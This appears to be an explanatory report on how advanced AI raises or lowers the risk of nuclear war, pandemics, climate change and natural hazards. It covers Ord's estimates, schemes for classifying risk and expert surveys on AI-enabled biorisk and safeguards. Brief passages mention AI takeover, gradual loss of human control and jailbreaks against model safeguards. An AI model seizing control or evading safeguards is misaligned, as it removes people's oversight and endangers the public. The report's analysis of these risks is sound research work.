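# How Advanced AI Raises or Lowers the Risk of Nuclear, Biological, Climate and Natural Catastrophes

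## What it means for AI to raise or lower the risk of another catastrophe

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can make a nuclear war, pandemic, climate disaster or natural disaster more or less likely, or more or less deadly. These effects are indirect because AI changes what people know or can do, while the war, pandemic or disaster itself causes the harm.

For example, AI could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war during an alert. The United States has a policy of launch on warning, which means retaliating after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, this could leave less than 20 minutes to decide. AI tools that gave leaders the relevant information quickly would leave them more of that time to think. A tool that mistook something harmless for an attack would put leaders under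 the same time pressure when no missiles were coming.

In September 1983 an automated Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight passing through cloud for five incoming American nuclear missiles. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not report an attack because he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. His distrust of the system was the safeguard, and an officer whose equipment had a long record of correct alerts might have believed the warning.

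Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing American warning systems are semi-automated and that newer AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI is being integrated into nuclear weapons systems without the safety frameworks to manage it.

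AI can affect the risk of nuclear war without controlling the missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always depend on human decisions about politics and war, and notes that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in late 2024 never to give AI the authority to launch. This is a good answer to the film plot in which a computer starts the war, but it doesn't address how AI could influence the information and time people have when they decide. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that current systems could amplify people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

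### Basic terms

Much of the vocabulary for such effects comes from *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* (2020), by the Oxford University philosopher Toby Ord. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Human extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable worldwide tyranny would also count.

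A global catastrophe is an event that seriously harms people worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Some researchers set a numerical threshold, such as the death of at least 10% of all people in a single disaster, which Ord mentions on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020). The Black Death may have reached that threshold. The influenza of 1918 spread almost everywhere but killed only a few percent of the world's population, so it counts as a global catastrophe under the broader definition but not under the 10% threshold.

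A hazard is the event or process that directly causes harm, such as a nuclear exchange, a pathogen or an eruption. A risk factor raises the probability of a catastrophe without being the hazard itself, and a security factor lowers that probability. Ord uses the last two terms for existential catastrophes, but they apply equally well to global ones.

### How a war can be a risk factor

Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He estimates that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight each other in that time. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, the threat of great-power war accounts for roughly one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. That is more than 150 times his figure for all natural hazards combined.

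War counts as a risk factor here, even though it kills people directly, because no past war has come close to ending humanity. According to the researcher Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022) in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, the Second World War killed about 75 million people, or 3% of the world's population, and a war would have to be some 30 times deadlier to kill everyone. Ord's estimate for nuclear war itself is only a tenth of a percentage point, a small part of the 1.7 he attributes to great-power war, so most of that danger must come by other routes. As he told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a world without the prospect of such a war would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. For example, a war could lead a government to engineer a pathogen, which would become the hazard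 if it escaped.

Even the fear of a war can have this effect. American scientists built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War, but the United States and the Soviet Union built their large arsenals, submarines and intercontinental missiles afterwards, when each expected the other to attack. Those weapons remain, although the two countries never fought that war.

Clare puts the chance of an existential disaster from great-power war before 2100 at 1% to 2%. This is close to Ord's figure, but Clare knew Ord's work, so the agreement is weak confirmation. He left international tension out of his numerical model because he could not tell whether it raises or lowers the risk. Tension makes treaties harder to reach and speeds up the development of dangerous weapons. But it may also lead states to invest in defences and to adopt different policies, so that a single mistake does not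 affect every country at once.

Ord warns that people can use the concept of a risk factor to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, because almost everything society values, including better education, might reduce existential risk a little. The same problem can arise with AI, since it affects nearly every activity. Calling AI a risk factor is informative only when someone specifies the hazard and how AI affects it.

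### Estimates for the main hazards

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives a rough probability of existential catastrophe from each major hazard over the next hundred years. The researcher Michael Aird included these figures in a public database of such estimates. The right-hand column below shows the direction in which Ord's view of each risk had moved by his February 2024 talk on the subject.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate, 2020 | His view in 2024 |
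|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed, for pandemics as a whole |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Mixed, for pandemics as a whole |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | Not revisited |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Not revisited |
| All natural hazards, without pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Not revisited |

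The nuclear figure of 0.1% is the product of two guesses by Ord, a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within the century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. AI could change either probability, by making war more or less likely or by changing how well the survivors cope. The size of AI's effect also depends on which kind of catastrophe an analyst has in mind. If AI doubled the chance of full-scale war to 10%, the chance of a global catastrophe would rise by about five percentage points, but existential risk would rise by only a tenth of a point.

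The estimate for natural hazards is the best supported. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. Estimates for engineered pathogens and nuclear arsenals rely on judgement because no comparable record exists.

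Climate change appears in the table as a hazard, but Ord also treats it as a risk factor because it takes up money, talent and diplomatic goodwill that governments could spend on other dangers. He guesses that this indirect effect adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point of risk, probably more than the direct effect.

Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, the text of the 2024 talk, offered no new numbers. He had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far. His reasons for the changes of direction were these:

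- **Nuclear war.** Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to fighting each other. The last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in two years, and Ord thought that stockpiles would probably grow. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn.
- **Climate change.** Emissions were heading for a path between the lower two of the four standard scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk had come from the chance, about one in six on the old figures, that the true value lay above 4.5°C.
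- **Pandemics.** Covid-19 exposed weak institutions, and spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing even afterwards. On the other side, several vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two.

Ord distinguishes between changes in climate risk and changes in our estimate of it. Lower emissions reduced the danger, while the new range for climate sensitivity only showed that the danger had been smaller than scientists feared. Similarly, an AI system that improves a forecast may change only the estimate of a risk, unless somebody acts on the forecast.

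All these figures are one author's judgements of order of magnitude. Ord writes that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird found even that margin surprisingly narrow in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), and the other estimates in his database support his view. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction through nuclear war by 2100, ten times Ord's figure for a wider class of outcomes. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave 0.005% for a nuclear war leading to a collapse without recovery or the end of human life. James Fodor, in a direct reply to Ord, put the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, more than 10,000 times below Ord's estimate of existential risk, though he asked readers not to take his number very seriously. The ranking of risks is also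 open to dispute, since Pamlin and Armstrong placed nuclear war above synthetic biology. Ord's numbers are a useful starting point for asking where a given change in risk would matter most, but they are too uncertain to support fine comparisons.

### Why AI can push in both directions

AI can be both a risk factor and a security factor for the same hazard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* describes both effects in the nuclear case. AI that processes satellite and radar signals could give decision-makers more time. AI that finds and tracks another country's nuclear forces could be destabilising, because a state that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has a reason to build more of them or to use them early. Both applications pick out patterns in large amounts of sensor data, one to detect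 an attack and the other to locate targets.

AI's effect on biological risk depends largely on who uses it. Ord notes that biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote his book, and that DeepMind has since published 200 million using its AI program AlphaFold. He sees no direct effect on existential risk, but he expects faster biology to bring new dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. He is more worried about language models that teach people how to make and release a pathogen. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but as more people become able to, the chance that one of them wants to grows. Ord also describes technologies that mostly help defence, such as cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that can spot an unknown pathogen in waste water. AI that improved only those would be much easier to classify as a security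 factor.

Whether AI raises or lowers risk can also differ from one hazard to the next. AI does not change the odds of a supervolcano erupting and can change only the number of deaths, through better or worse warning, food supply and government. With a pandemic, AI can affect both the chance that one begins and the harm it causes. Nuclear risk also depends on how rivals respond, because a tool that makes one country feel safer can make another feel exposed. A single figure for AI's effect on catastrophic risk would therefore combine gains and losses that have little to do with each other.

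### AI systems at the end of 2026

The size of these effects depends on what AI can do, which has changed since Ord's talk in February 2024, when he described language models as not inherently agents and said they might level off near human ability. By December 2026 the strongest general-purpose models routinely work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect. "Advanced AI" here means general-purpose systems at or beyond this level, not the much narrower semi-automated tools in existing missile-warning systems.

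### Where the subject ends

This report covers people using AI to cause or prevent another kind of disaster. It also covers AI errors that contribute to one, such as a faulty warning that leads a president to order a nuclear launch, because the hazard is nuclear war and a human made the decision. It excludes catastrophes in which AI systems themselves seize control. An AI system releasing a pathogen to take power would therefore count as AI takeover, even if the deaths came from disease. Ord rates "unaligned" AI as the largest single existential risk, at one in ten, which is more than half of his total.

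Published estimates do not always follow this distinction. Aird could not tell whether Ord's one-in-ten estimate covers only AI systems that pursue their own goals, or also malicious people's misuse of AI and the harm AI might do by destabilising nuclear strategy. A nuclear war that AI helped to cause could be counted under "nuclear war", "unaligned AI" or both. Anyone who adds an allowance for AI's indirect effects to Ord's total may therefore be counting some of them twice.

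## How analysts classify AI's indirect effects

Some researchers classify AI's effects on other catastrophes by what went wrong, others by the steps that led from AI to the disaster, and others by the defences that could have stopped it. The choice affects how they add up risks and whom they hold responsible.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Many researchers divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI unethically, for example to make fake videos to disrupt politics. In an accident, the system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's incentives and circumstances.

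Their historical example is the role of railways in the First World War. European armies depended on interlocking train timetables, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise and could not mobilise partially. On one prominent account, this helped to start and widen the war, even though nobody misused the trains and they ran as intended. Historians still debate that account.

AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI that tracks a rival's nuclear forces could push even a government with only defensive aims to escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this is.

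Analysts distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by considering what would have happened if one person or organisation had behaved differently. Stopping a malicious user can remove much of the danger from misuse, and hiring a more careful engineer can do the same for an accident. A risk is structural if the danger would have stayed about the same because others faced the same pressures.

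Those pressures also contribute to events that look like simple accidents. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that feature off. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore treats structural risk as overlapping with accident and misuse, and warns that reserving the term for cases where structural causes are "especially important" would leave its boundaries vague.

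### Paths from AI to each hazard

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, drew a graph with AI on the left, sources of existential risk on the right, and arrows for the causal steps between them. They wanted to show that AI could contribute to existential catastrophe without reaching human-level intelligence. The main paths are:

- AI can worsen relations between states. An arms race over AI could take money and attention away from other dangers, and could lead developers to neglect safety. If the rivalry became a great-power war, states might develop or use nuclear or biological weapons.
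- AI can change the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. In the graph this matters only because it affects relations between states.
- AI-driven social media can spread false information and deepen political division. Governments then make worse decisions, and the public responds less well to pandemics and climate change.
- AI can strengthen large technology companies, whose lobbying may also weaken political decisions.
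- AI surveillance can give a state more power over its citizens and so make a lasting repressive regime more likely.
- Two arrows run straight from AI to a hazard. One represents people using AI to engineer pathogens, which the authors called speculative in 2022. The other represents emissions from training AI models.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen judged relations between states especially important for future research because these relations affect five of the six sources of risk in the graph. They also warned that such comparisons are "speculative at best", because the graph doesn't show how strong each effect is, and a single arrow could matter more than the other paths combined.

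They foresaw no significant effect on natural hazards such as asteroid impacts, apart from general effects such as worse political decisions. They acknowledged that AI could help people deal with both natural and man-made dangers, but deliberately left out its benefits. Every arrow in the graph therefore represents an increase in risk, so the graph cannot show whether AI makes the world safer or more dangerous overall.

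### Multiplying the chances that defences fail

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, began with the defences. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience allows humanity to survive even if it does. A hazard causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so the probability of extinction is

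p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response then fails, and e is the chance that resilience fails after that.

As an invented example, suppose a type of pandemic has c = 10%, g = 20% and e = 5%. The chance of a global catastrophe is 10% × 20%, or 2%, and the chance of extinction is 5% of that, or 0.1%. Ord's estimate for nuclear war has much the same form but merges the first two steps.

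Halving any of the three probabilities halves the risk of extinction, but the effect of a cut in percentage points depends on the starting value. In the example, lowering c from 10% to 5% halves the risk, while lowering g from 20% to 15% reduces it by a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability people can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% because the impact would affect the whole planet almost at once, so governments would do more good by spending money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies than on trying to lower g.

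This calculation can include AI's benefits as well as its harms. If AI helped attackers enough to double c, but sped up vaccine design enough to halve g, the chances of a global catastrophe and of extinction would both stay the same. But twice as many outbreaks would start, and some would kill many people before anyone contained them.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat risk factors as damage to the defences. Bad government, for example, can weaken every layer against many hazards at once. If it raised c, g and e by a fifth each, to 12%, 24% and 6%, the risk of extinction would rise by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73).

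The multiplication is valid even when the layers depend on each other, because g and e are the chances of failure after the earlier layers have failed. But analysts can make mistakes if they change one number and assume the others stay fixed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not model these interactions, but they gave the example of traffic restrictions that slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment.

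### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first appeared in 2018) borrows a formula from disaster research: risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure. For a city, an earthquake is a hazard, weak buildings are a vulnerability, and being in an earthquake zone is exposure. The paper criticises research on existential risk for concentrating on hazards and neglecting the weaknesses that could let a smaller shock do great damage. Its formula is looser than the one for defence layers because it does not define units for the three terms. The formula mainly expresses the idea that people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard.

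They also sort vulnerabilities by cause. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food. Others come from omission (a failure to act), negligence (acting without enough care) or intention. Their example of an intended vulnerability is launch on warning with fallible sensors, where a government knowingly accepts some danger of accidental war to make its threat to retaliate credible.

Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) used the same three terms in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. They reviewed the literature, held two expert consultations and asked specialists which of 302 catalogued hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. Using 254 responses, they selected the ten hazards with the highest agreement. All 26 people who judged international armed conflict thought it could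 escalate, while opinion on flash floods split 38 to 39.

Respondents pointed out that AI and climate change were missing from the catalogue, and the authors added them as processes that can create, modify or amplify other hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. The addition doesn't measure how much AI amplifies any of them, but it is evidence that specialists saw a gap in the list. AI did not go through the agreement test that produced the ten hazards.

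The Federation of American Scientists takes a similar view in its Converging Risk Report, which examines AI's effects on threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. The Federation describes AI as changing the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks, and how they interact.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses "hazard" for something much earlier in the causal chain. In his biological weapons example, the hazard is the capable AI model, the event is the release of the weapon, and the consequence is the deaths. He describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, and whether the harm is a direct or a second-order effect. He acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. Some of his ratings are hard to accept. For example, he rates the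 reach of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", which he defines as harm that falls mainly on those directly involved. But a pandemic would spread far beyond them.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. In the decisive case, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or its potential. Most of these scenarios involve AI seizing control. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Accumulative risk is closer to AI's effects on other catastrophes, since the final shock need not come from AI.

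In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) sets out a related argument in which AI causes several kinds of harm that worsen one another and together lead to catastrophe. He suggests that the harms could interact by weakening society's ability to respond to other problems. For example, unemployment could cause unrest, and repeated AI-assisted attacks could use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Wealthy people might be too well protected to notice the damage, and disinformation could make it harder to agree on a response.

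Bales claims only that this outcome is plausible enough to investigate. He concentrates on how things could go wrong and sets aside cases in which AI helps more than it harms. He discusses three possible endings at length, which are extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human control and AI takeover. He mentions in a note that a weakened society would also be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war.

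### Five cases under each scheme

The table applies these schemes to five cases: a terrorist group that uses AI to make a biological weapon, an AI tool that falsely reports a nuclear attack, emissions from AI data centres, a health agency weakened by AI-generated disinformation and cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up vaccine design. An asterisk means that the scheme's source classifies that case or a very similar one. The other entries are based on the source's definitions.

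| Scheme | AI-assisted bioweapon | False nuclear warning | Data-centre emissions | Weakened health agency | Faster vaccine design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | Structure | Misuse and structure | Not a risk |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Direct path from AI to biological risk* | No path of its own | Direct path from AI to environmental risk* | Path through social media | Set aside as a benefit |
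| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Malicious failure of prevention* | Accidental failure of prevention* | Failure to cooperate on prevention | Risk factor, mainly weakening response | Stronger response |
| Liu and colleagues | Greater hazard | Intended vulnerability* | Greater hazard | Institutional vulnerability | Lower vulnerability |
| Stauffer and colleagues | Biological hazard amplified by AI* | Nuclear hazard amplified by AI | AI adding to climate change | Vulnerability amplified by AI | An opportunity, not classified |
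| Kasirzadeh | Accumulative: a harm or the final shock | Accumulative: possible final shock | Accumulative: environmental harm* | Accumulative: weakened society | Not a risk |
| Bales | Misuse* | Accident | Not discussed | Reduced ability to respond | Set aside as a benefit |
| Chin | AI model is the hazard* | Unintended failure | Data centre is the hazard* | Second-order effect | Not a risk |

Only two of the eight schemes have a natural place for faster vaccine design, because the other six classify harms. Someone who used one of those six to judge AI's overall effect on pandemics would include AI's help with a bioweapon and leave out its help with a vaccine, even if the same model had helped with both.

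The false warning also shows a gap in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's graph. Its paths to nuclear war run through worsening relations between states, and it has no separate path for a technical error in peacetime.

### Whether the bioweapon is an AI risk or a biological one

The schemes disagree most about bioweapons developed with AI. Chin and Bales count them among the risks from AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify the release of an engineered pandemic by terrorists without mentioning AI, since the defences against the disease are the same however it was designed. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen fall between these positions. They treat AI as a cause and biology as the source of the existential risk.

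The best definition of the hazard depends on what the classification is for. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people could do with it, so it makes sense to treat the model's capability as the hazard. A health ministry has to prepare for a pathogen whatever its origin, so it can treat the pathogen as the hazard. Combining lists made for these different purposes causes problems.

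Adding separate risk estimates can count AI-assisted attacks twice. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic is 3%, with AI-assisted attacks accounting for one percentage point of that, and a separate estimate puts the total risk from AI at 10%, including the same attacks. Adding the two gives 13%, but the combined figure should be about 12%. This overlap can easily arise. The briefing note by Stauffer and colleagues, for example, lists engineered pathogens both under deadly pandemics and as an example of AI-related hazards.

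Accumulative risk can cause the opposite confusion. If AI weakened a society's institutions and a natural pandemic then destroyed the society, Kasirzadeh's definition would make this an AI catastrophe, while an analyst who sorted by hazard would call it a natural pandemic. Bales notes that harms that interact raise a similar problem. When disinformation makes a bioweapon deadlier, an analyst could attribute the extra deaths to the disinformation, the weapon or both.

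The simplest way to avoid double counting in the total is to classify each catastrophe by the hazard that does the direct harm, and to record separately whether AI made it more or less likely or deadly. A bioweapon developed with AI's help then counts once, as a biological catastrophe with AI as a risk factor. If AI also speeds up vaccine design, the same record lists that as a security factor. This method leaves open how much of the risk to attribute to AI when several causes were necessary.

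### Who is responsible

Labels also influence whom people blame and what they try to change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that "misuse" directs attention to the malicious user's motives and access to the technology, and "accident" to the engineer's competence and caution. They think structural risks often need shared rules, because a company or country that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals.

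However, calling a risk structural can excuse people who deserve blame. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Another participant noted that harm through negligence falls between accident and misuse, since nobody intended it but somebody should have prevented it. Under the legal categories that Liu and colleagues use, a developer who ignored clear evidence that a model could help to make a pathogen would be negligent, even though only the terrorist intended the attack.

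In the bioweapon case, several parties can also share responsibility. Chin distinguishes upstream measures, which limit what a biological design tool can do, from downstream measures, which make a pandemic less likely or less severe. Developers control many of the upstream measures, while health agencies are better placed to carry out many of the downstream ones. Chin concludes that upstream measures are necessary but insufficient, and classifying the attack as biological does not excuse developers from taking them.

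The schemes classify the false nuclear warning differently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a resulting war an accident, because nobody wanted it. Liu and colleagues call the underlying vulnerability intentional, because a government chose to keep its missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be wrong. Both descriptions are correct, but investigators who looked only for an accident might examine only the company that built the faulty tool, without asking why its error could start a war.

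## How much of a risk can be attributed to AI

Ord measures a risk factor by subtracting one probability from another. The first is the probability of a catastrophe with the factor at its present level. The second is the probability with the factor at its lowest achievable level:

contribution = P(catastrophe | factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe | factor at its minimum)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the chance of a nuclear war over some period is 5% with AI as it is now, and would be 4% with as little AI as possible. AI then contributes one percentage point to the risk. If the second figure were 6%, AI's contribution would be minus one point, and AI would be a security factor.

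The two probabilities are hard to estimate because only one of the two worlds exists, so at least one figure has to come from judgement or a model. Whoever makes the estimate also has to decide what "minimum" means for AI.

### Choosing a baseline

The minimum level of great-power war is a century in which the great powers do not fight each other. The minimum level of AI is much harder to describe. A world with no AI at all would lack spam filters, machine translation and much of the software that interprets satellite images. It would also have a different history, since companies and governments would have spent the money and talent on something else. Nobody can say much about the risk of a pandemic in that world.

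Some forecasters think AI's influence is already too widespread for this comparison. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), those who attributed a large share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming part of every path to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and considered the main dangers from other sources substantial in their own right. Even if the first group is right, AI's involvement in a disaster would not show that AI made the disaster more likely. For example, a health agency might use AI throughout a pandemic that would have been just as bad without it.

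A world with slower AI progress is easier to imagine. The same survey, which ran in May and June 2026, asked for forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress.

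The difference, $24 billion, is the extra loss that experts expect with faster progress. It leaves out the losses AI would cause in the slow scenario, where criminals would also use it. The rise from $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion doesn't measure the effect of slower AI, since some of that growth might have happened without AI. The same comparison would work for a pandemic or a war, though cybercrime on this scale is not a global catastrophe.

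Another possible baseline has equally capable AI with better safeguards. This shows how much risk people could remove while keeping the technology.

The best baseline depends on the decision. A government considering limits on the pace of AI development needs to compare the risk at the current pace with the risk at a slower one. A company deciding whether to block certain biology questions needs to compare the risk from its model with and without the block. A world without AI is of little use to either as a baseline, because neither can choose it.

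### A survey of biosecurity experts

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of comparison to biological risk. For the study, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, more than half of whom reported experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. It also recruited 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

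The researchers asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then described 13 things that AI might be able to do by early 2026 and asked how each would change the forecast. One of these was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

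They also asked participants to suppose that AI had enabled a given share of non-experts to make live influenza virus, first without new safeguards and then with them. With the safeguards, developers would keep the strongest models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

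| Situation | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, describes the superforecasters' results as similar. Some of the other AI capabilities also raised the experts' median by about as much as the virology test did.

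The 0.4% is a reduction from 1.25%, not from 1.5%, because the experts considered the safeguards only in the influenza scenarios. In the influenza scenario, the capability raises the risk by 0.95 percentage points above the unconditional forecast, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of those points. By the experts' figures, most of the extra risk comes from AI that has the capability but lacks the safeguards. The two numbers should not be added, because they are largely the same risk measured from different baselines.

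TIME reported the findings under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had forecast only human-caused epidemics, so if natural pandemics stayed as likely as before, overall pandemic risk would rise less than fivefold. The article also described the 0.4% as the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic, but that figure includes epidemics that people cause without AI.

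### When AI had already met a condition

The forecasters gave their answers between December 2024 and February 2025. Most did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the test until after 2030. But SecureBio, a non-profit working on pandemic prevention, was already testing AI systems, and by April 2025 it had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team. The forecasters did not know about this testing when they answered.

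It is tempting to conclude that the risk is therefore 1.5%. To see whether that follows, it helps to look at what the 0.3% meant. It was not a forecast for a world without AI, or even for a world in which AI failed the test. It was an average over everything the experts thought might happen. For a single forecaster with these two numbers, the forecasts should satisfy

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

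where p is the chance that AI meets the condition and r is the risk if it does not. If p is 10%, r is about 0.17%. The gap between passing and failing is then 1.33 points, rather than the 1.2 points that comes from subtracting the baseline. The equation also limits p to 20%, since any higher value would make r negative. The medians of a group need not fit together this neatly, because different people can supply each one.

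A forecaster who believed these numbers and learned that AI had passed the test should have raised their estimate to 1.5%. But AI would not have caused all of that increase. A conditional forecast estimates the risk given that the condition holds, and removing the capability would not necessarily reduce the risk by the full increase.

An extreme example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose there is a 20% chance that anyone with patience and an internet connection can make a dangerous virus more easily than experts believe. The annual risk of an epidemic is 1.1% if making one is easy and 0.1% if it is hard, and AI does not change either figure. The overall forecast is 0.2 × 1.1% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or 0.3%.

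Now suppose AI has a 90% chance of passing a virology test if the work is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. If AI passes, the probability that the work is easy rises from 20% to 69%, and the forecast rises to about 0.8%. The new forecast is correct, but withdrawing the AI would not reduce the risk, because its test result only revealed a danger that was already there.

The estimates in the real survey probably combined what the AI would cause with what its test result would indicate about AI progress. Its advice on failed experiments could plausibly help someone make a virus. But passing the test years earlier than expected would also suggest that AI was progressing rapidly and that much stronger systems would exist by 2028. Some of the increase to 1.5% may reflect the danger from those later systems. That danger would still come from AI, but removing virology advice from one model would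 not prevent it.

The surprise of an AI passing early could also have made forecasters trust the test less. An expert who had believed that only a very capable AI could pass might decide that the questions measured laboratory skill less well than expected. The right forecast would then be below 1.5%.

A later survey gives some support to this reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after AI had passed the test. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline and far below 1.5%. The two surveys used different panels and questions, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed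 their mind.

Parry and colleagues then told participants that, in a laboratory trial, access to mid-2025 language models had not significantly improved novices' success. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. This drop reflected only a change in people's beliefs, because the trial had not made any AI system safer or any virus harder to build.

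The same forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given that result, their median forecast for an outbreak was 0.7%, a little over twice the original. This increase is smaller than the fivefold gain in laboratory success, which makes sense if a would-be attacker faces other obstacles too.

Ord estimates that a tenth of existential risk would disappear without great-power war. This estimate raises the same difficulty, because a century without such a war would probably also have better diplomacy and steadier governments, which would reduce some dangers by themselves. Part of that tenth may therefore disappear for reasons other than the absence of war.

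### A model of one kind of attack

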